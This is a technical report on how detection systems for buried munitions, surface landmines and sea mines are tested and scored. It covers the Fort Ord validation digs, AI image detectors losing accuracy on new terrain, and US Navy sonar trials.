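A small project at Fort Ord shows what these checks can establish. The army planned to burn off vegetation in an area called Unit 23 and wanted to remove large shells near the surface because they might explode in the fire. Fort Ord Cleanup's *Unit 23 Risk Reduction* defines the targets as 155 mm projectiles, 8-inch projectiles and anything larger. The contractor had to remove them to a depth of two feet near the roads where the fire crews would work, and to one foot farther in, where the main danger was to aircraft overhead.

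The older EM61 sensor detected 1,279 objects with signals at least as strong as the weakest expected from a 155 mm projectile. A crew then took stationary readings over all of them with a MetalMapper 2x2, finishing in July 2018 according to Fort Ord Cleanup's *MR Status* (2018). The analysts classified 171 objects as likely targets and 45 as inconclusive, and could not analyse another 26, which left 242 to dig. They confidently rejected the other 1,037, cutting the number of planned digs by 81%.

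The excavation results are harder to reconcile. Fort Ord Cleanup reports 242 excavations and lists 146 targets, 71 pieces of clutter and 25 validation digs that found no targets, which add up to 242. But validation digs normally sample rejected objects, so the 25 should be in addition to the 242 objects the analysts wanted to dig, for a total of 267. The crew may have dug only 217 of those 242 objects, or it may have dug them all and the summary omits what 25 of them were. If the validation digs instead came from the 242, they provide no evidence about the rejected objects. The right explanation cannot be determined from the published figures.

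The 146 targets included 32 quality-control seeds and 29 government seeds. The other 85 were large projectiles already on the site, and only three of those were unexploded ordnance. The crew also recovered two smaller unexploded shells, one 75 mm and one 105 mm, both filled with high explosive.

Those two shells did not count as targets because they were smaller than the projectiles the project was looking for. The 1,037 rejected objects were therefore not all "harmless" in the ordinary sense. An analyst could correctly reject a live 105 mm shell because the task was to identify large projectiles. That may be acceptable for protecting fire crews on land closed to the public, but it would be a poor basis for building houses there.

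If the 25 validation digs were a random sample of the rejected objects, finding no targets among them would show, at 95% confidence, that at most about 115 of the 1,037, or 11%, were targets. Lowering that limit to 1% would have taken about 250 digs that found no targets, roughly doubling the excavation. According to Fort Ord Cleanup, crews carried out 104 additional validation digs at Broadway Bypass, another Fort Ord project. If those digs were a random sample and found no targets, the limit would be just under 3%.

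The seeds provide stronger evidence than the validation digs about how many large projectiles remain in Unit 23. If the 61 recovered seeds were all the seeds on the site, they support a detection rate of at least 95%. At 95%, the 85 projectiles found would imply that about four remained, whereas the validation digs cannot rule out 115. The 29 government seeds alone support a rate of at least 90%, and at 90% about nine would remain.

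This comparison assumes that the real projectiles were as easy to find as the seeds. Validation digs do not depend on that assumption, and they might uncover a type of munition that nobody thought to plant. Project teams need both checks, but a couple of dozen validation digs can expose an error only if it is common.

### Two objects that look like one

If planners bury every seed on its own, the seeds are a poor guide to how well munitions lying beside other metal will be detected. At Camp Butner in 2010, analysts had trouble separating a projectile from nearby scrap. *The Saga Continues* (Weller, Bancroft and colleagues, 2025) reports that the industry began paying close attention to the problem in 2022, when new data indicated that the advanced sensors might not reliably distinguish two neighbouring objects.

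A merged signal may look like clutter, as it did at Camp Butner. Two similar shells may also look like a single larger one, and if the crew stops digging after finding one, the other stays in the ground.

Before classification begins, analysts commonly merge nearby detections into one location so that the crew doesn't have to visit the same object twice. The Department of Defense warns that merging over too large a distance can cause positioning failures, and recommends setting the distance according to the site's munitions, the sensor and the spacing of the survey lines.

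In 2024, the engineering firm Jacobs used a sensor called the APEX to test nine arrangements of neighbouring objects at two project sites. Some paired two of the standard steel pipes used as seeds, and others paired a pipe with spent small-arms casings. Weller and colleagues, who report the results, include staff of Jacobs and of the APEX's manufacturer, White River Technologies. They had a commercial interest in the technology, but the results they report are not flattering.

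With two pipes, the software sometimes reported two objects and sometimes a single larger one. The result depended heavily on the signatures in the library and the rules for deciding whether two nearby detections were duplicates. In some tests, a single object matched the library better than two did, so choosing the best match would have given the wrong answer. With a pipe and casings, the software always reported one target from the site's library, which is a safer mistake because a crew would still dig there.

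The usual quality measures would not have alerted an analyst to the merging, because in every test at least one reported object met the industry's standards for position and for how well the model reproduced the sensor's readings.

Weller and colleagues also used simulated data to vary the arrangement of the pipes more systematically. They placed two small pipes end to end and increased their depth until the software could no longer distinguish them. They then moved two pipes apart at a fixed, fairly shallow depth, and moved a small pipe away from a large one, to see whether digging within 25 cm of the reported position would recover both pipes.

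The half-acre test at Aberdeen uses the same 25 cm distance, but its scoring rules cover only circles that contain one target or none, which suggests that the planners keep targets apart. If so, a firm could pass without having to distinguish neighbouring munitions.

The effect on a real site could be large. Suppose a firm finds 99% of isolated munitions but only 60% of those beside other metal, and one munition in ten lies beside other metal. It would find about 95% overall. A test using only isolated seeds would put the rate at 99%, so the firm would miss about five times as many munitions as the test implied.

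In March 2024, the Army Corps of Engineers issued interim guidance that addresses this gap. Weller and colleagues report that it requires "data usability seeds", which project teams place near other metal to see how the sensor performs there. The teams cannot test every combination, because the Pentagon's library contains 354 items, which make more than 62,400 possible pairs even before accounting for depth, angle and scrap. Each team therefore has to choose the few arrangements its site is most likely to contain, using records of what troops fired there and what earlier crews dug up.

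## Trials of AI image recognition on drones and vehicles

Image recognition suits mines and munitions that lie on the surface, because a camera detects only what is visible. It is especially useful against plastic mines, which ordinary metal detectors often miss. Range-clearance software compares a signal with a library of known signatures, whereas an image detector learns from thousands of pictures in which people have drawn boxes around the mines. The detector can do much worse on ground that looks different from the ground in those pictures.

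The British and American armies both showed such systems in 2026, but their public accounts contain no error rates. The measured results below come from university researchers.

### How testers score an image detector

The detector draws a box around each object it takes for a mine and gives the box a confidence score between 0 and 1. Testers compare its boxes with the ones people drew, using a measure called intersection over union (IoU):

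IoU = area the two boxes share ÷ total area they cover

Testers usually count an IoU of at least 0.5 as a detection. Suppose a mine 12 cm wide fills a box 20 pixels square. If the detector's box is the same size but 5 pixels to one side, the IoU is 300 ÷ 500, or 0.6. At 7 pixels, it falls to 260 ÷ 540, or 0.48. The tester then records both a false positive and a miss, although the box is only about 4 cm off and a disposal team would have found the mine.

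Two ratios follow from the comparison:

Precision = correct boxes ÷ all boxes the detector drew

Recall = correct boxes ÷ all boxes people drew

Precision and recall both change with the confidence threshold, so researchers often report average precision, which covers all the detector's boxes. They rank the boxes from most to least confident, note the precision at each box that finds another mine, and average those values over all the mines, counting zero for any the detector missed. Suppose the pictures show four mines and the detector's five boxes are, in ranked order, right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Precision at the three correct boxes is 100%, 100% and 75%, and the missed mine counts as zero, so average precision is 69%. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of this figure over the types of mine.

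None of these scores directly measures how many mines were missed. Recall resembles the probability of detection, but it is calculated from appearances in images, and a camera may film the same mine many times. Suppose ten mines each appear in 20 frames and recall is 80%. The detector may have found all ten mines in 16 frames each, or it may have found eight mines in all 20 of their frames and missed the other two entirely.

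Precision doesn't convert into false alarms per hectare either, because it depends on how common mines are in the test pictures. *SULAND_v2* (Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 4,436 American pictures, about 81% of which showed a mine. The best detector on these pictures had a recall of 67.5% and a precision of 88.3%. With 3,856 labelled mines, that means about 2,600 correct boxes and 345 false ones, or one false box for every 13 pictures. At the same rate, 1,000 pictures with only one showing a mine would produce about 78 false alarms and 0.7 correct detections, and precision would fall below 1%. Some of the false boxes were probably misplaced boxes on real mines, so the rate on empty ground may be lower. To get a rate per hectare, a tester would also need to know how much ground each picture covers and how far the pictures overlap.

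### What the two armies have shown

Project Ground Area Reconnaissance and Assurance (GARA) is a British effort to find explosive ordnance before soldiers reach it. The government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran a trial lasting several weeks with 33 Engineer Regiment, a bomb-disposal and search unit, at the regiment's base in Essex. Dstl's April 2026 press release, *Drones using AI to spot explosive dangers and help keep soldiers safe*, describes dozens of replica mines and munitions on varied terrain. Small drones sent sensor data to army operators, who used AI tools to locate and identify the replicas. New Atlas's *AI-powered drones make mine clearing faster and safer* lists optical and thermal cameras and magnetometers among the sensors.

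Neither Dstl's release nor the government's parallel announcement, *AI-powered drones to detect explosive threats and protect military personnel*, gives a detection rate, a false alarm rate or the exact number of replicas. New Atlas reports that the technical details are classified, so outsiders can't tell how many replicas the operators missed.

With so few replicas, even a perfect score of 60 out of 60 would have shown, with 95% confidence, only that the overall detection rate was at least 95%. If the replicas were spread evenly over four kinds of terrain, it would have shown a rate of at least 82% for each.

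Dstl also reports that the trial demonstrated rapid retraining for new threats and environments. According to New Atlas, an operator who sees an unfamiliar threat on the screen can upload the picture to update the model. This is valuable when an enemy keeps changing its designs, but fast retraining doesn't show that the updated model detects the new threat or still detects the old ones. Dstl plans further trials this year to guide procurement, and buyers will need the retrained model's detection rates for new and old threats, even if the public never sees them.

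The US Army's Ground-based Multi-Mission Payload is a set of sensors and software for ground vehicles. The army's C5ISR Center, a research organisation, demonstrated a prototype at Fort Belvoir, Virginia, in April 2026. *Army researchers modernize breaching for ground platforms through AI-enabled explosive hazard detection* (Lafontaine, 2026) reports that researchers have mounted it on a military vehicle, an eight-wheeled robotic carrier and a robot dog. An AI model detects and classifies threats and adds them to a map that the crew shares with the command post. The center's public-affairs office produced the article, which praises the system's speed but gives no error rates. It calls the prototype a proof of concept and says the team still has to try it in other climates and soils.

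In August 2026, the army's 20th Engineer Brigade tried out unmanned mine-clearing equipment in a project called Sandhills. According to Militarnyi's *UGVs and UAVs Instead of Sappers* (2026), the engineers ran software from the company Safe Pro on a driverless Ford pickup, with a Black Widow drone overhead, to assess routes and trace the edges of minefields. Safe Pro says its system draws on about 3 million images and covers 150 types of munition, but neither figure measures what share of the mines in a field it detects.

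Colonel Jeff Burgess, the brigade's commander, said that a person should confirm any lethal action, such as setting off a line charge (a string of explosives that blasts a path through a minefield). That person would not catch a mine the software missed, and neither would an analyst who sees only flagged images. This gap is serious because the software also plans routes through ground where it has found no threat.

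On the published evidence, the Sandhills events were demonstrations, like the one at Fort Belvoir, although Militarnyi calls them tests. A demonstration can show that the equipment works together and that soldiers can use it, and it can produce useful advice. Lafontaine reports that soldiers' comments at the C5ISR Center led to software changes on the same day. A measured test needs a record of every target, scoring rules agreed in advance and a count of all the errors. It also needs one fixed version of the software, because errors made before and after a change belong to different systems.

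DefenseScoop (2026) reports that the army plans laboratory tests of companies' detection algorithms for breaching operations, in which troops force a path through mines and obstacles. The army wants algorithms that work despite clutter such as frisbees, tyres and foliage. Testing them all on the same material would make the comparison fair, though a laboratory test would not reproduce the dust, vibration and tired crews of a real breach.

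Safe Pro also says its software is in active use in Ukraine for humanitarian and agricultural work. Militarnyi reports this claim but gives no error rates, and use alone is weak evidence of accuracy. A clearance organisation in Ukraine could measure accuracy by withholding the software's map from deminers until they had fully cleared a field, then comparing the map with what they found. This would test the software on weathered, half-hidden mines that no tester had placed.

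### Butterfly mines on new ground

The PFM-1 is a Soviet plastic mine, about 12 cm wide, that aircraft and artillery scatter over large areas. Soldiers call it the butterfly mine because of its wings. *Deep Learning and Multiview-Based Detection of Scatterable PFM-1 Landmines* (Karwandyar, Pingel and Nikulin, 2026) tested how well a detector trained on pictures of this mine would work elsewhere.

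Red Sky Alliance, a security firm that summarised the study, says the researchers used several drones and smartphones to take more than 5,800 pictures of an inert PFM-1 mine in different seasons and light. They photographed it on bare ground, gravel, short grass, light snow and plant litter. They then trained two versions of YOLOv11, a fast image detector, one only on the mine and its backgrounds and the other also on COCO, a public collection of labelled pictures of everyday objects. The additional pictures might help the
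second version distinguish a mine from litter.

*AI landmine detection reveals bigger problems in computer vision testing* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports the results of an out-of-sample test. For this test, the researchers collected new pictures at new places with different cameras. The pictures showed the inert mine and painted 3D-printed replicas, which cost about a dollar each in plastic.

| Training data | Precision, original collection | Recall, original collection | Precision, new collection | Recall, new collection |
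|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFM-1 only | 57% | 93% | 74% | 24% |
| PFM-1 and COCO | 94% | 85% | 80% | 14% |

On the new pictures, the detectors missed between 76% and 86% of the mines. Precision rose for the detector in the first row, but mainly because it drew far fewer boxes. For every 100 mines, it drew about 163 boxes on the original pictures, of which 93 were right, and about 32 on the new ones, of which 24 were right.

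On the new pictures, the version trained with COCO was worse at detecting mines, finding 14 for every 24 that the simpler version found. Red Sky Alliance says it did modestly better, but on these figures that is true only of precision.

The method can still be useful despite its low recall. Binghamton University (2026) quotes Karwandyar as calling it a first-pass analysis, meant to establish whether an area is hazardous at all. If each mine has a 24% chance of detection, and detections are independent, the software has a 99.6% chance of flagging at least one mine in a field of 20, but only a 56% chance in a field of three. Using it to choose a footpath would be reckless, because it would have a 76% chance of missing any given mine.

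A team that goes to look for a flagged mine also needs its position. Red Sky Alliance reports a mean location error of about 1.75 metres, seven times the 25 cm allowed in the accreditation test at Aberdeen. A search circle with that radius has 49 times the area. Cadets at the US Military Academy are working on the same problem, according to DVIDS's *Swarm Trooper research allowed to autonomously identify landmines* (2026). A drone's coordinates alone do not accurately locate a mine at the edge of the image, so the cadets also use the drone's height, orientation and camera angle.

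Rock-Torcivia also reports precision, recall and mAP of 75% to 80% for the replicas, against 60% to 70% for the inert mine. These figures must come from different pictures or a different threshold than those in the table, because two groups with recall of at least 60% cannot have a combined recall of 24%. Even so, the gap matters because a trial that uses only replicas, as the British one did, could overstate how well a system finds real munitions. Kunichik reports a more encouraging result in *Landmine Detection with a Mobile Application*, where a phone app trained on replicas had a recall of 89% on pictures of actual mines.

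### From Italy to the United States

The PFM-1 study used only one type of detector, YOLOv11, so its poor results might not apply to others. Lekhak and colleagues compared 35 detectors from nine families. They trained all of them on 22,756 pictures of two plastic mines, the PFM-1 and the PMA-2, taken from video that a ground robot filmed over grass and gravel in Italy. They tested them on other Italian videos and on videos from the United States, where the vegetation, slope, camera angle and appearance of the mines were different.

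All 35 had a lower mAP on the American pictures. The table shows five of them.

| Detector | Recall, Italy | Recall, US | Precision, Italy | Precision, US | mAP, Italy | mAP, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv12-Small | 84.7% | 39.7% | 91.8% | 45.9% | 90.8% | 47.0% |
| YOLO11-Large | 84.3% | 43.0% | 90.0% | 53.7% | 90.6% | 52.9% |
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50) | 75.0% | 59.9% | 92.5% | 78.5% | 85.1% | 72.3% |
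| D-FINE-XLarge | 76.4% | 36.1% | 91.1% | 97.8% | 77.9% | 44.9% |
| RF-DETR-Large | 80.5% | 67.5% | 93.2% | 88.3% | 88.0% | 79.9% |

YOLOv12-Small had the highest mAP of all 35 models in Italy, but its share of missed mines rose from 15% there to 60% in the United States. A buyer could not have seen this drop from the Italian results alone. RF-DETR-Large did slightly worse in Italy but much better in the United States, where it missed about a third of the mines. But it is slower, processing 22 images per second on a powerful graphics processor compared with 401 for YOLOv12-Small, so it might not suit a fast vehicle or a small drone.

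The PFM-1 result is unlikely to be due to one unusually poor model, because all 24 detectors in the YOLO families had a recall of 78% to 85% in Italy and 19% to 43% in the United States. Bigger models weren't reliably better. The soil, plants, camera angle and mines all changed between the two sites, so the comparison cannot show which change lowered recall. RF-DETR-Large was the best of 35 detectors on a single set of American pictures, and its lead might shrink at a third site.

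Lekhak and colleagues found that mistakes in the ground truth can badly distort these scores. Ground truth in the range trials came from surveyed seeds and digging, but here it came from people drawing boxes. An earlier version of the same dataset had missing mines, boxes around empty ground and boxes in the wrong place. Measured against the corrected labels, the original Italian labels had a precision of 62% and a recall of 51%. The American labels had the names of the two mines swapped. Fixing that error alone raised the average mAP of five detectors from 10% to 35%, although the boxes the detectors drew were unchanged.

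Wrong labels can also make a good detector score poorly. When the researchers scored the same detections on the Italian test pictures against both sets of labels, the average mAP was 43% with the old labels and 87.5% with the new ones. A seeded test field reduces this problem, and *A Comparative Evaluation of UAV-Based Remote Sensing and Geophysical Techniques* (2026) uses one to compare nine kinds of sensor over the same targets.

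### Height, heat and vegetation

A drone that flies higher photographs more ground but captures each mine in fewer pixels. With the same camera, a mine that is 40 pixels wide from 5 metres is 20 pixels wide from 10 metres and 10 pixels wide from 20 metres. A picture taken from 20 metres covers 16 times the area of one taken from 5 metres.

Gallagher, Oughton and Kosecka measured the effect of height on detection and tried blending ordinary images with thermal ones, since a mine and the soil around it are often at different temperatures. Their best detector reached a mean average precision (mAP) of 86.8%. Detection worked best at a height of 5 to 10 metres with 10% to 30% thermal imagery in the blend.

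They report 35,640 evaluations, but these come from just 114 test images. *AMLID* (2025), a related dataset by Gallagher and Oughton, shows how such a total can arise. It has 27 trained models and 1,320 test images across eleven levels of thermal blending, and 27 times 1,320 is 35,640. Testing each model under the same conditions is good for comparing blends and heights, but it adds much less evidence about new places. Lekhak and colleagues note that the dataset covers two seasons and several kinds of light but has no separate test in another region.

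Plants hide mines from overhead cameras. In *Towards Operational UAS-Based Landmine Detection*, Baur argues that vegetation height and density may be the most important consideration for finding objects from drones. An earlier study by Baur and colleagues found that detection also got worse when soil partly covered the mines. A recall figure for "grassland" is therefore of little use unless the tester also records how tall the grass was and how much of each mine was visible.

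Some researchers are trying to fill gaps in training data with synthetic images. *Diffuse the object, keep its label* (2026) points out that pasting a cut-out mine onto a photograph cannot reproduce its shadow or place it among plant stems, and builds three-dimensional scenes instead. Training on such images may improve a detector, but testers still need real images to find out, because a detector could do well on synthetic scenes by learning patterns specific to the software that rendered them.

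### Near-duplicate pictures

Developers often set aside a random 20% of their pictures for testing and train on the rest. This works badly with video because neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and about 96% of the test frames will have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. The detector can then score well by recognising a particular mine beside a particular stone from the training footage.

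Lekhak and colleagues report that the model in *Applying deep learning to automate UAV-based detection of scatterable landmines* (2020), an early study by Baur and colleagues, was 99.3% accurate on test images only partly withheld from training but 71.5% accurate on completely withheld ones. Baur has since developed mine-detection software with Safe Pro, according to Scientific American.

Testers can fix this by splitting the data by site, so that all pictures from one place go into either training or testing. Keeping whole videos together is not enough. The Italian test in *SULAND_v2* used separate folders of video, yet its scores did little to predict the worse results in America. Each mine should also appear in only training or testing, because a detector may otherwise learn to recognise the scratches and paint of a laboratory's only inert mine.

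A team with pictures from five sites can train on four and test on the fifth, repeating until it has tested on every site. It should report the result for the worst site as well as the average, and consider the number of sites when judging how strong the evidence is. The American test has 3,856 labelled mines, but they come from only ten folders of video, so they provide much less evidence than 3,856 independent trials would.

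### Confidence scores on unfamiliar ground

A detector's confidence scores are calibrated if detections scored at 0.9 are right nine times out of ten, as an operator might expect. Training does little to ensure this on new terrain, where a detector can give high scores to unfamiliar rubbish and low scores to mines in unfamiliar soil.

The threshold has the same weakness. Lekhak and colleagues set each detector's threshold to the value that best balanced precision and recall on the Italian images, then kept it for the American ones. This reasonably simulates a unit arriving somewhere new without changing its settings. A lower threshold might have recovered some of the missed mines, and would be preferable under the cost rule for digging.

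To check calibration, testers group the boxes by score and compare each group's scores with the share of its boxes that contain mines. If 50 boxes on a new site score around 0.9 but only 30 contain mines, operators should treat a score of 0.9 as a 60% chance of a mine on that site, at least until they have more data.

This check covers only the boxes the detector drew. On the American pictures, D-FINE-XLarge was right about 97.8% of its boxes but missed 64% of the mines. An operator who inspected every alarm would have found nearly all of them correct and could easily have concluded the detector was excellent. Only someone who already knew where the mines were would have noticed the misses.

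A unit can deal with this by laying replicas on the new ground before it relies on the system, much as clearance teams plant seeds. If the system finds all 29 of 29 replicas, the unit can claim a detection rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence, provided that the trials are independent and the replicas are as hard to see as real mines. If the unit has to lower the threshold to find them all, it should test again with a fresh set in new positions, because it has fitted the threshold to the first set and can no longer use that set as evidence.

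Software can also estimate its own uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025) tests a method that runs each picture through the network many times, switching off different parts at random. If the answers vary widely, the software flags the picture as unreliable. The tests used simulated ordnance under controlled conditions, and lead researcher Lekhak and his colleagues now say that the method's reliability on real, unfamiliar ground remains unresolved.

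### Retraining makes old results out of date

A neural network uses many of the same internal settings for every object it recognises, so training it on a new type of mine can change how it responds to the types it already recognises. The British and American systems both depend on frequent updates, so their test results can go out of date quickly.

*SULAND_v2* shows how an update can improve a detector in one place and worsen it in another. The researchers trained the smallest YOLOv8 detector on the old Italian labels and again on the corrected ones. Its mAP on the Italian test, scored against the corrected labels, rose from 60.1% to 84.7%, but its mAP on the American pictures fell from 36.6% to 30.7%. An Italian test alone would have missed this decline. The four larger versions all improved on the American pictures, by between 1 and 15 percentage points. The researchers used a single random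 seed throughout, so the small detector's decline may partly reflect chance in training.

Developers can catch such losses by testing every new version on a regression set, a fixed collection of pictures that they never use for training. The set should cover each type of mine and each kind of terrain, with a separate score for each. A single total could hide a loss, because the old and new versions could both find 270 of 300 mines even if the new one found 15 more large anti-tank mines and 15 fewer butterfly mines.

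Because testers run both versions on the same pictures, they can compare the results mine by mine and count only the mines that one version found and the other missed. Suppose the new version misses 15 mines that the old one found, and finds five that the old one missed. If the two versions were equally good, a result at least this bad for the new one would happen only about 2% of the time. The developers should then keep the old version in service while they look for the cause.

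The regression set cannot contain a threat that nobody has seen before, so the new mine needs a separate test with pictures not used in the retraining. The set also becomes less useful over time, because developers who check dozens of versions against it will gradually tune the software to those pictures. An independent tester should therefore hold a second set that the developers never see, and add pictures from new sites as troops encounter them.

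## Sea trials of mine-hunting systems

Some sea mines lie on the seabed or sink into it, and others float above an anchor, held by a cable. Cameras have a range of only a few metres in murky coastal water, so navies search for mines with sonar, which sends out pulses of sound and records the echoes. A side-scan sonar, towed behind a boat or carried by an underwater vehicle, builds an image of the seabed on both sides of its track. A mine on the seabed appears as a bright echo with a dark shadow behind it, where the sound couldn't reach. Rocks, oil drums and pieces of wreckage can look much the same.

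As on land, mine hunting begins with detection and classification. Navies call a detected echo a contact and classify it as mine-like or not. The next step is identification, usually by a camera or a diver at close range, to establish whether a mine-like object is a mine. The last is neutralisation, which destroys the mine, normally with an explosive charge. Sonar can detect and classify objects over a wide area in one pass, but each identification needs a separate visit.

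### How navies measure a search

The probability of detection and classification is the share of mines in the searched area that the sonar detects and the software or operator then classifies as mine-like. If the sonar detects 95% of the mines and the operator classifies 90% of those as mine-like, the probability is 85.5%.

False classification density is the number of contacts wrongly classified as mine-like per unit of area searched. This definition comes from the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office reviews trials independently of the armed services. A navy has to limit this density, because otherwise a system could meet its detection requirement by classifying every rock as a mine.

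Search rate is the area covered per hour. The sustained rate is lower because it includes launches, repairs, repeat passes and visits to contacts.

Percentage clearance is the share of the mines that an operation destroys. Clearance is about 72% if the sonar covers 98% of the area, detection and classification together succeed 85.5% of the time, identification 95% and neutralisation 90%. Remaining risk is the danger to ships afterwards. In a channel that held 20 mines, 72% clearance would leave between five and six. If each had a 1% chance of damaging a passing ship, the ship would have about a 5.5% chance of being damaged on each transit.

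Checking false contacts can take far longer than the search itself. Suppose a sonar searches a channel of ten square nautical miles at one square nautical mile per hour. It finds all five mines in the channel but also produces 20 false contacts per square nautical mile. If each visit to a contact takes half an hour, the search takes 10 hours and visiting the 200 false contacts takes another 100.

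| Plan | Search hours | False contacts to visit | Hours visiting contacts | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 10 | 200 | 102.5 | 112.5 |
| One pass at twice the speed | 5 | 200 | 102.5 | 107.5 |
| One pass with half the false contacts | 10 | 100 | 52.5 | 62.5 |
| Two passes, visiting only contacts seen on both | 20 | 40 | 22.5 | 42.5 |

Doubling the search speed saves five hours, while halving the number of false contacts saves fifty. The last row assumes four in five false contacts fail to reappear on the second pass. But discarding contacts that don't appear on both passes can also discard mines. If each pass has an independent 90% chance of detecting a mine, only 81% of mines will appear on both.

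### The AN/AQS-20 sonar

The US Navy has used this two-pass method to compensate for a weak sonar. The AN/AQS-20A is a towed body that can hold up to five sonars. In the Remote Minehunting System, which the navy began in 1993, an unmanned, partly submerged diesel craft towed it. DOT&E reported in 2015 that the sonar had exceeded its limit on false classifications and had not met its requirement for locating contacts in depth. Comparing several passes reduced false classifications to an acceptable level in some conditions but not all. The navy had planned its search rates around a single pass.

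The largest trial was between April and August 2015 aboard USS Independence, a Littoral Combat Ship (a small warship designed for coastal waters). The crew used four of the unmanned craft and six sonars. In 58 days at sea, they launched a craft 24 times and recovered it 18 times. Only 15 of the launches brought back at least some of the expected data. The ship averaged five hours of mine hunting a week, less than a tenth of what the navy had planned. At five hours a week, the one-pass search in the table would take more than 22 weeks.

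The navy and the test office, DOT&E, disagreed about how often the craft broke down. After trials in autumn 2013, the navy reported an average of 192.5 hours between serious failures, while DOT&E calculated 31.3 hours from the same trials. DOT&E found that the navy had counted time spent analysing data after the craft was out of the water, and had left out several failures that stopped missions. If failures occur at a constant rate, the navy's figure implies a 95% chance of completing a ten-hour mission, and DOT&E's implies 73%. In the 2015 trial, the craft and sonar together averaged 15.6 hours between failures, which implies a 53% chance on the same assumption.

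The trial also exposed a fault in how the ship handled its list of contacts. The sonar often detected the same mine several times, and software was supposed to merge those detections into one position. In several cases it did not, so the ship's helicopter was sent to attack a mine it had already destroyed. The accreditation test at Aberdeen counts a duplicate as one false positive, but at sea a duplicate can waste a helicopter flight.

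The navy cancelled the programme in early 2016. According to DOT&E, the navy concluded that shore-based tests had made the craft seem more mature than it was.

An unmanned surface boat now tows a newer sonar, the AN/AQS-20C. The sonar completed 12 missions on four test ranges in its developmental test, which was meant to check the design against specifications, according to the Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), the navy's buyer of ships and equipment. Operational tests, which are meant to try the complete system with ordinary sailors under realistic conditions, followed in August and September 2022.

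DOT&E's *AN/AQS-20X Minehunting Sonar and Tow Vehicle (all variants)* reports that some test events departed from the approved test plan and that further testing was needed. DOT&E also told the navy to fix every software failure seen in the tests and then retest the system. The navy had already declared the sonar operational in spring 2023. DOT&E reserved its findings on effectiveness for a classified report, so no detection rate for the AN/AQS-20C is public.

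### Knifefish off Boston

Knifefish is an untethered underwater vehicle that searches for moored, bottom and buried mines. General Dynamics built it with a low-frequency sonar that can penetrate the seabed. After each mission, machine-learning software aboard the host ship processes the recorded data.

In May 2019 the navy ran an operational assessment, an early trial with navy operators, near the entrance to Boston harbour. DOT&E describes 12 missions, six in each of two areas, against targets approved as substitutes for foreign mines. On two of them, the operators launched a second vehicle nearby to see whether the two would interfere with each other.

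DOT&E does not publish the number of targets. The programme manager, Captain Jon Rucker, told Warrior Maven that the navy had laid eight for an earlier assessment in Narragansett Bay, Rhode Island. Even if Knifefish had found all eight, that would support only a detection rate of at least about 69%, at 95% confidence.

The Boston trial tested Knifefish in conditions similar to those in which the developers had tuned its classification software, and against a limited range of mine types also used in development. This was a more serious weakness than the trial's size, because it left DOT&E unable to judge how Knifefish would perform in new waters or against other mines. Lekhak and colleagues showed how much such changes can affect image detectors on land.

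The trial also did not measure how well Knifefish could tell mines from rocks and debris, so there is no basis for estimating how many hours false contacts would take up. DOT&E could not fully assess how burial depth affected performance, even though finding buried mines was one of the main reasons for buying the vehicle.

Knifefish exceeded the navy's requirement for availability (the share of time it was ready for use) but missed the one for reliability. Hardware failures ended two missions early, and faults in the analysis equipment delayed the results. DOT&E concluded that Knifefish needed further development. Rucker said it had "performed well against a variety of surrogate targets". He may be right about the targets it encountered, since DOT&E's main objections concern what the trial left out.

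In *Acquisition of the Navy Surface Mine Countermeasure Unmanned Undersea Vehicle (Knifefish)*, the DoD Inspector General warned against buying the vehicle too early and estimated that the navy could spend another $751.5 million on it and might not get the planned capability. In fiscal year 2024, the navy removed the first version of Knifefish from the Littoral Combat Ship's mine-hunting equipment, according to DOT&E's *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)*.

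### The Littoral Combat Ship's mine-hunting package

The navy calls this equipment the mine-countermeasures mission package. An unmanned boat tows either the AN/AQS-20C or sweep gear, which imitates a ship's sound and magnetic field to set mines off. A helicopter carries a laser for finding mines near the surface and a separate system for neutralising them.

The package had its main operational test in August 2022. A navy official quoted by the blog Navy Matters (2023) said that the unmanned boat had completed about 230 hours of mine hunting over 33 missions against a "simulated minefield". The average of about seven hours per mission was a large improvement on the 2015 trial. Navy Matters asks whether "simulated" meant inert mines in the water or mines that existed only on a computer. Virtual mines can exercise the crew's procedures without testing whether the sonar detects anything.

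The navy declared the package operational in March 2023, before completing the initial operational test. It carried out no further operational tests of the package in fiscal 2023, 2024 or 2025. DOT&E's latest assessment, in the ship's entry of its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026), is that it still cannot determine whether the package is effective, because it has too little data on the helicopter's laser and neutraliser. The navy fielded both in fiscal 2016 without a full operational test, and has said it does not intend to conduct the tests needed to provide that data.

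Nobody can calculate percentage clearance without knowing how well the neutraliser works, although an undetermined result does not mean that the package fails. If the search and identification steps together deliver 80% of the mines to the neutraliser, clearance would be 76% with a neutraliser success rate of 95%, and 40% with a success rate of 50%.

DOT&E's *Unmanned Influence Sweep System (UISS)* calls the sweep gear "not operationally suitable" because of low reliability and availability, and the 2026 report repeats that finding.

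In June 2025, the Secretary of the Navy nevertheless certified that ships with the package, together with other mine-clearing units, could replace the older Avenger-class minesweepers and mine-clearing helicopters in the Middle East. Retired navy captains and defence analysts told Military Times (2026) that the package was less effective than the ships it replaced. They have relevant experience, but a fair comparison would require the package and the older ships to search the same field of test mines.

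### How the seabed affects automatic recognition

A mine stands out on flat sand, but marine growth, rocks and ripples cover the sonar image with bright patches and shadows that can trigger false detections or hide real mines. Performance also falls with distance from the sonar, because sound arriving at a shallow angle leaves longer shadows. Detection is difficult directly below the vehicle too, where sonar coverage is poor.

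In *Terrain characterisation for online adaptability of automated sonar processing* (2024), Guerneve, Loizou and colleagues describe how an underwater vehicle could measure this difficulty during a mission. They work for SeeByte, an Edinburgh company that develops automatic target recognition software, which searches sonar images for mine-like contacts.

One method puts simulated mines into the sonar images that the vehicle has just collected. The software first estimates the shape of the seabed, then places a three-dimensional model of a mine on it and calculates the echo and shadow the mine would produce. A neural network makes the result look more like a real sonar image. The recognition software then searches the altered image. Because the positions of the added mines are known, the vehicle can calculate how many the software found and how many false alarms it raised. Repeating this with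 mines in different places produces a map of detection probability. The process takes between half a second and a minute for each section of sonar data.

In one example, the software did worse in marine growth than on flat seabed, and worse at long range than at short range. The results appear as shaded maps instead of a detection rate for each type of seabed, so a navy could not use them to predict clearance.

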